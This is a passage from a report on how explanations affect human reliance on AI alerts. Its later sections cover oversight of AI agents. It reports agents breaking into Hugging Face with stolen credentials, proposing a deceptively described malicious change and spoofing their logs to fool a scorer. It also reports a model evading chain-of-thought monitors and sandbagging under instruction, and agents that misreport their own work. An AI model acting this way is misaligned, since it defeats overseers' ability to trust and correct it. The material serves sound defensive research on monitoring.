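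This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without help, which left few right answers for bad advice to change. If about half of them answered before seeing the AI's output, and each saw two or three wrong outputs, the whole group had roughly 22 right answers that the AI could have changed. A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and followed the AI more often, is better evidence that expertise matters.

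There is also some evidence that the written explanations helped physicians judge their own reliability. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could be valuable even if accuracy doesn't improve, because an operator who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague.

In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says, "The same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner." For alert triage, the study's lay people are probably a fair guide to new staff, or to experienced operators facing a fault they have never seen. The physicians are a poorer guide to a skilled control-room team, which would do much better than 11.5% unaided. All participants judged from a single image, without a patient's history or a physical examination, while an operator can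 usually look up logs and trends. The effect on lay people seems likely to have the same direction in alert triage, but its size may differ.

### Wrong explanations of right answers

Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, tested wrong explanations with 136 people. A test divided them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. For each of 12 photographs, they named the bird, saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and answered again. The explanation was either a short description of the bird or three similar photographs. The prediction and the explanation could each be right or wrong, and each person saw three examples of each of the four combinations, so the AI's prediction was right half the time.

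Spitzer and colleagues count an explanation as correct if it fits the species the AI predicted, even when the prediction is wrong. For example, the AI predicted an orange-crowned warbler when the bird was a Tennessee warbler, but explained this with three photographs of Tennessee warblers. They count that explanation as incorrect, although it showed the right species.

When an expert's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the expert kept the right answer 29% of the time if the photographs were correct, meaning that they fit the AI's prediction, and 57% of the time if they were not. Apparently, three matching pictures of the wrong bird convinced experts, while mismatched pictures made them suspect a mistake. With written descriptions the effect was smaller and went the other way, with experts keeping their right answers nine percentage points more often when the description was correct.

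The non-experts had the opposite problem. Without help they named only 6% to 8% of the birds correctly, so their best strategy was to copy the AI every time, which would have scored 50%. They scored about 49% with correct explanations, but with incorrect ones they scored 43% when given descriptions and 37% when given photographs. This drop was partly because the mismatched photographs led them to reject correct predictions.

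The photographs are comparable to the similar past cases on the Boxberg dashboard. If the dashboard shows three earlier clogs for a coal mill whose sensor has failed, an experienced operator might look for a fourth clog because the three cases agree. If it shows three unrelated faults for a mill that really is clogged, a new operator may dismiss the alert. Both risks seem plausible in a control room, but Spitzer and colleagues' percentages are a poor guide to how often they would occur, because a real system would not produce the four cases in equal numbers.

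The figures for the non-experts also need caution. They had very few correct first answers to keep, so their measured self-reliance is based on perhaps two dozen decisions. In one passage, the paper reports that they followed correct advice more often when explanations were incorrect, which conflicts with its own breakdown by explanation type.

### More detail for breast-cancer clinicians

Adding true information can also make decisions worse. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast scans as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images without help, then ten in each of four conditions that gave them progressively more information. The table gives estimates from the study's statistical model.

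| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 73.6% | 3.22 |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 74.1% | 3.17 |
| The same, plus the tumour's location | 66.3% | 3.26 |
| The same, plus areas of high and low confidence | 66.8% | 3.08 |

All four versions were better than no AI, but accuracy was about seven points lower with the two richest displays than with the diagnosis alone. The richest display also took longer to use, and clinicians found it harder to understand.

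The experiment can't show which kind of mistake increased, because Rezaeian and colleagues did not separate the images the AI got right from those it got wrong. Agreement fell with the richest display, which suggests that clinicians rejected more correct diagnoses. With the tumour's location alone, accuracy fell but agreement did not, so clinicians may have accepted more wrong diagnoses. The AI was 81% accurate in its own tests. If the images were typical, a clinician who accepted every diagnosis would have been more accurate than the average clinician in all four conditions, so underreliance was probably a large part of the problem.

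All the clinicians also saw the conditions in the same order. They had judged 30 images before the first of the two richest displays appeared, so tiredness could explain some of the decline. The experiment gives alert designers a reason to test a simple display against a detailed one and to record the two error rates separately. It is weak evidence that showing a fault's location on a diagram would harm operators, who often need the location to send someone.

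### Committing to a judgement first

The most direct countermeasure is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the system's. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, which covers designs that make people think before they accept an answer, among the methods with a positive effect on reliance. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. In their experiments, showing the output first increased the share of people who were right only when the AI was right. The increase averaged 8.4 points among lay people and was 19 points among physicians given written explanations.

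These figures are less convincing on inspection. The increase among lay people was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The measure also works badly for physicians. If their accuracy on images that the AI got wrong was the usual 11.5%, they would get two such images wrong 78% of the time while ignoring the AI completely. Final accuracy did not differ between people who answered before seeing the AI's output and people who saw it first.

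Having people give their own answer before they see the system's output also doesn't remove overreliance. The lay people who lost 21 points when wrong outputs came with written explanations appear to have answered first and then changed their answers.

When an alert arrives, the display can show the readings but hold back the explanation and the recommended decision until the operator has entered a quick verdict. At a minute each, 109 daily alerts would take nearly two hours, although operators would spend some of that time looking at the readings anyway. It is probably best to reserve the method for alerts where a mistake would be serious, and for a small random sample of the rest. The sample would let the plant calculate both measures of relative reliance from its own operators' decisions.

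### Showing sources, inconsistencies and partial explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested features that might help people notice a wrong answer. In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. The explanations gave supporting details for the answer and did not claim to show how the model had arrived at it.

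| Feature | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Higher | Higher |
| Sources | Higher, but less so than with explanations | Lower |
| Explanation that contradicts itself | Not tested | Lower than with a consistent explanation or none |

Sources were the only feature that helped with both kinds of answer. The equivalent for an alert is a link from each statement to the log entry or chart that supports it. The links help only if people open them, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI search in which participants rarely opened them. Language models also sometimes cite sources that are inaccurate or don't exist, so a claim-by-claim check of the text should include the links.

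The evidence on inconsistencies is thinner, since only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. It fits the behaviour of the bird experts, who were better at sticking to their right answers when the photographs clashed with the prediction. But the non-experts rejected correct predictions because of similar clashes. Highlighting contradictions is therefore useful when they are more common in wrong outputs than in right ones, which a plant can check with past alerts. Even then, a contradiction is a reason to check the alert further rather than close it.

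A partial explanation leaves some of the reasoning to the reader, for example by showing the operator the unusual readings without stating a cause. Raees and Papangelis connect this approach with research on getting people to reflect on their decisions, but they give no figures for its effect. It may suit an analyst with twenty minutes better than an operator with two. The reader also has to be able to supply the missing reasoning, and a beginner who can't interpret the readings might guess.

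Raees and Papangelis also list second opinions as helpful, but report no clear effect from showing the AI's uncertainty. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 used novices, so a method that worked for novices still needs to be tested with operators.

### Making it cheaper to check

People weigh the effort of checking an output against what they might gain from it, according to research that Raees and Papangelis summarise. They are less likely to overrely on AI when a mistake would matter, as with an email to their boss, than when little is at stake, as with judging the mood of a tweet. By this account, an explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes a mistake easier to find. As a rough rule, a check is worthwhile if

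- chance that the output is wrong × cost of an uncaught error > cost of the check

Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong and each uncaught error adds an hour to an analyst's work. A check that always finds the error saves six minutes on average. An analyst could reasonably skip the check if it meant searching the logs for ten minutes. But when the alert names a scheduled scan, as in the earlier example, the analyst can confirm it in one minute and should do so every time.

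A list of sensor contributions usually doesn't make an alert easier to check, because it describes the detector's calculation and not the plant. This may be part of why explanations reduce overreliance in some experiments and increase it in others.

An explanation can make people rely more on a wrong output, even when they have other information to check it against. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants, each with a suitability score from an AI system. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Participants adjusted the inaccurate scores more than the accurate ones, so they had noticed something was wrong. But those who also received explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't, although everyone had the same CVs. The explanations made little difference when the scores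 were accurate.

The same thing could happen with severity ratings. If a system rates a serious intrusion as minor and gives plausible reasons, an analyst may raise the rating a little and still leave the alert at the bottom of the queue. The explanation should point to both the evidence that supports the rating and evidence that could show it is wrong, such as the role of the affected machine.

### Seeded test alerts

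A plant can measure overreliance on the job by mixing in test alerts whose correct answers are known. With ordinary alerts alone, a plant where 10% of outputs are wrong would need about 500 alerts to collect 50 wrong outputs, and it might never learn that some of the ones operators accepted were wrong. If operators accepted 35 of 50 wrong test outputs, the plant could estimate overreliance at 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With only ten wrong test outputs and the same acceptance rate, the margin would be about 28 points.

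In similar experiments, Xu and colleagues and Spitzer and colleagues fixed how many wrong outputs each person saw. These experiments are good precedents for using known mistakes to measure reliance, but they were not designed to test whether regular exposure to such mistakes keeps people alert, which is the other reason a plant might seed them.

The tests take time away from real alerts, and too many would change how often operators expect the system to be wrong. Operators may also learn to recognise them, so the tests should be old alerts in their original format, shown at times of day when such alerts normally occur. The system has to reveal the test as soon as the operator decides, before anyone stops a pump or disconnects a computer. Replaying past alerts in a simulator is safer where even a brief mistake could be dangerous.

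A useful set would include both right and wrong alerts, each with accurate and wrong explanations. Wrong alerts with accurate explanations would show whether operators look for facts outside the alert, and right alerts with wrong explanations would show whether they give up when the first suspected component turns out to be healthy. If operators do badly only on right alerts with wrong explanations, the plant should fix the explanations before asking operators to be more sceptical.

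## Explaining alerts about AI agents

Some alerts concern AI agents, which may edit code, browse the web or run experiments for hours. Often another language model monitors the agent by reading the record of its work and deciding whether a person should look at it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now monitors all external use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools.

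A monitor at a water plant receives numbers, and an attribution method can divide the anomaly score among them. A monitor for an AI agent receives a long record of commands, results and messages, often with the agent's own written reasoning, and it can explain its verdict in plain language. A reviewer therefore gets readable explanations without extra effort, but they may not describe what led to the agent's action or the monitor's verdict.

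### More than anyone can read

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Reading them all at one minute each would take about 1,170 hours. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, a total of 144 working hours at eight hours a day.

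The agents' own transcripts were far longer. There were about 1,300, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). A million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, reading all of them would take about 65,000 hours.

The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents wrote over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

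The analysis agent made a subtler error in summarizing the actions of an agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. The summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Another analysis agent, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the original summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

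A reviewer who works from such a selection can't easily tell what is missing. An operator can open the full list of 51 sensors and see what the short version left out, but nobody can skim a transcript of a million tokens. Asking people to approve each step as it happens can cause "approval fatigue", in which users face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*).

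### Three texts that can each be wrong

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project but to keep all saved results. The agent deletes a folder of results, and a monitor raises an alert. The reviewer may see three texts about the same event:

| Text | Example | What would show it to be unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | "Deleted folder: results_old" | The storage system's own records show that the folder is still there, or that a different one is gone |
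| Agent's reasoning | "These are temporary files, so I can remove them" | The agent deletes the folder even when the files are clearly labelled as final results |
| Monitor's rationale | "The agent deleted data the user wanted to keep" | The monitor still raises the alert when the deletion is removed from the record |

The log should describe what the agent did, the agent's reasoning should describe how it came to do it, and the monitor's rationale should describe how the monitor reached its verdict. If a display merges all three into one paragraph, operators cannot tell which kind of evidence supports each statement.

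The log is usually the most reliable of these, but it can be false. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents replaced part of the system that runs their commands, so that the transcript recorded one command while another ran. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". METR found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the tampering it found consisted of small, obvious tests, but its automated search missed some cases, and more skilful tampering might leave no trace. A designer can reduce this risk by taking the log from a system that the agent cannot change.

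In the "SPOOFTEST" case, the agent revealed the trick by writing in its reasoning that the false output had worked. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and they seem to have expected it to read their actions but not their reasoning. A reviewer with access to both could have compared them.

Logs can also be wrong without tampering. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was ordering food online. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and a study participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

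### The agent's reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argued that demand for user-friendly systems was making chains of thought more plausible, possibly at the expense of faithfulness. They reviewed two kinds of test, both from 2023.

One kind of test changes a part of the input that should not matter. A model had to say whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. It chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the researchers swapped the labels, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throws. Each explanation sounds reasonable, but neither mentions the order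 of the options, which seems to have determined the answer.

The other kind of test changes the reasoning itself. Researchers cut it off partway or insert a mistake, then have the model finish from there:

- dependence on the reasoning = answers that change / all answers tested

If few answers change, the model had probably computed them before it wrote the reasoning. This makes the reasoning less trustworthy but doesn't prove it false, since the model may answer an easy question the same way with or without the written steps. For an agent, the test would require replaying the task in a copy of its working environment, so that the agent doesn't delete the real folder again.

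These tests suit engineers who want to know why an agent acted. A reviewer looking for misbehaviour can use less faithful reasoning, because a mention of a plan to cheat is useful even if the reasoning describes the decision badly. OpenAI separately measures monitorability, which the system card for GPT-6 Astra describes as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour (quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*).

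According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper in mid-2025 that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. The news site Forkast reports that this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes monitorability as "significantly lower" at most output lengths.

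When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from such instructed tests. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Astra may well behave better, but if the monitor relied on the model's reasoning, part of the drop could be because that reasoning reveals less.

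A drop in monitorability mainly weakens the case for *dismissing* an alert. Suppose 8% of alerts are real, as in the earlier example, and the reasoning looks incriminating in 1% of false alerts.

| Real alerts with incriminating reasoning | Chance the alert is real if the reasoning is incriminating | Chance the alert is real if the reasoning looks clean |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 63% | 6.6% |

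In the second row, an incriminating passage is still strong evidence, but clean reasoning barely changes the probability from the original 8%. A display should therefore quote any incriminating reasoning, but should not present its absence as a sign of innocence.

Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a neural network that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly, which lets it do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by the effect on Astra, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

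### The monitor's reasons for its own verdict

When a monitor produces the verdict itself, a tester has no attribution to check its rationale against, claim by claim. Even if the rationale cites real log entries, it may not describe why the monitor raised the alert.

Removal tests, like those for sensor attributions, can check this. In the deleted-folder example, a tester could:

1. Replace the deletion in the record with a harmless command, such as listing the folder's contents, and rerun the monitor. The alert should disappear.
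2. Restore the deletion and remove the user's instruction to keep the results. The alert should disappear or become less severe.
3. Change something irrelevant, such as the agent's name or the order of the possible verdicts. The alert should stay the same.

If the alert survives the first two changes, the monitor may be reacting to something missing from its explanation, such as a suspicious word elsewhere in the transcript. The monitor can also give different verdicts on identical input, so the tester should repeat each run several times and compare how often the alert appears. The record must also stay consistent, because the monitor could infer the deletion from a later message that still refers to the deleted folder.

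A rationale can pass these tests and still be wrong about the agent. The analysis agent that played down the malicious change to Hugging Face's code may have accurately reported its own assessment, but the assessment was wrong. A reviewer therefore needs links to the underlying entries, as in "Deleted results_old (storage record); user asked to keep saved results (message 3); agent's stated reason: temporary files." The reviewer can check each part against its source and can see that "temporary files" is the agent's own claim.

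### What people missed in the full record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, to study how people check an agent's work. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser to carry out tasks. Its standard display lists the planned steps, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the initial experiment, participants ran several tasks at once and could correct the agent along the way. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price, so it made an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants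 noticed.

The display contained all of these errors, but participants found it long and repetitive. Many checked only the final answer, or looked at the details only if the answer seemed odd. One participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

In the next experiment, which compared three shorter displays, participants had to say whether the agent's finished answers were right. A flowchart showed the steps the agent had taken, a cited summary linked phrases in a short text to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

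| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly (of 23) | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 | 57% | 391 s |
| Cited summary | 12 | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 | 77% | 525 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. This mistake is natural with a flowchart, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still read the wrong price. Participants did best with the specification but took longest with it, and some found it hard to follow without the surrounding steps. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

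For the last experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record in one interface. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it opened the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard display. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

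| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions (of 48) | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not help participants catch more errors. They made two more correct decisions with it, but both were about answers that were already correct. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, though with so few participants the true effect could be zero. They were also more confident when they were wrong.

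The green ticks may be part of the cause. The researchers prepared them by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a tick. A monitor that draws on the same account would make the same mistake. It seems safer to show a tick only when something other than the agent's account confirms the result, and a question mark otherwise.

The participants checked answers to everyday questions, not alerts about misconduct, and they could use the browser to do the task themselves. A reviewer of a million-token transcript can't do that and might perform worse.

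### Can monitors find the decisions that matter?

Since people can't read everything, much depends on whether a monitor can pick out the few decisions worth checking. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark for this called AgentMonBench. It has three parts, each with 100 software projects or sessions:

- SpecGAP removes requirements from a project's description. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened description no longer specifies, such as how to score unanswered questions.
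- SilentSwap makes five changes to the code that contradict the description but leave all the existing tests passing. One example replaces exact matching of answers with a looser comparison of meaning.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and has to identify the decision and the evidence for it.

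Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. SilentSwap is a good test of this shortcut, which would miss all 500 of its changes.

Sun and colleagues tested eight language models as monitors on raw material and on a reorganised version of it. For agent sessions, ordinary code groups each request with the resulting actions and responses, then links the groups that belong to the same task. On FeedbackTrace, all eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in a larger share of sessions when given the reorganised version. The best share was only 61%, although Sun and colleagues had told the monitors in the prompt that every session contained a decision worth raising.

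When monitors failed, they often already had the relevant evidence. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three monitors, and in every failed FeedbackTrace case the monitor's input had included the relevant events. More complete logs would not have fixed these failures, because the monitors had not identified which decision mattered.

Most real sessions don't need a user's attention, so Sun and colleagues also mixed 50 sessions that did with 50 that did not. The last column shows the expected results if only 5% of sessions needed attention.

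| Monitor | Input | Sessions correctly flagged | False alarms | Alerts that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 90% | 88% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Reorganised | 94% | 84% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 50% | 40% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | Reorganised | 58% | 30% | 9% |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 46% | 36% | 6% |
| GLM-5.3 | Reorganised | 54% | 16% | 15% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, so despite its excellent result in the third column, its alerts are almost no help in identifying which sessions need attention. GLM-5.3 with the reorganised input was much more selective, but it missed nearly half of the sessions that mattered. These percentages are rough because there were only 50 sessions of each kind.

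Whether a session needs attention is partly a matter of opinion, since the benchmark relies on what one user objected to. Two other language models graded how well the monitors described each decision, and the average scores they gave on FeedbackTrace differed by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence scores are more reliable because ordinary code computes them.

Sun and colleagues also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on five research tasks, with and without the reorganised evidence and a set of review instructions. In one task, Codex had to verify a connection to an outside service. Without the additions, it reported that the check had passed. With them, it found that all four tests had passed by reusing a stored response, and told the user that nobody had tested the live connection. The log was accurate in both runs, but only the second report gave the user a reason to run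 another test. They ran each task only once in each condition, so the results show that such a review can work, but not how often it would. The review instructions alone might also have been enough.
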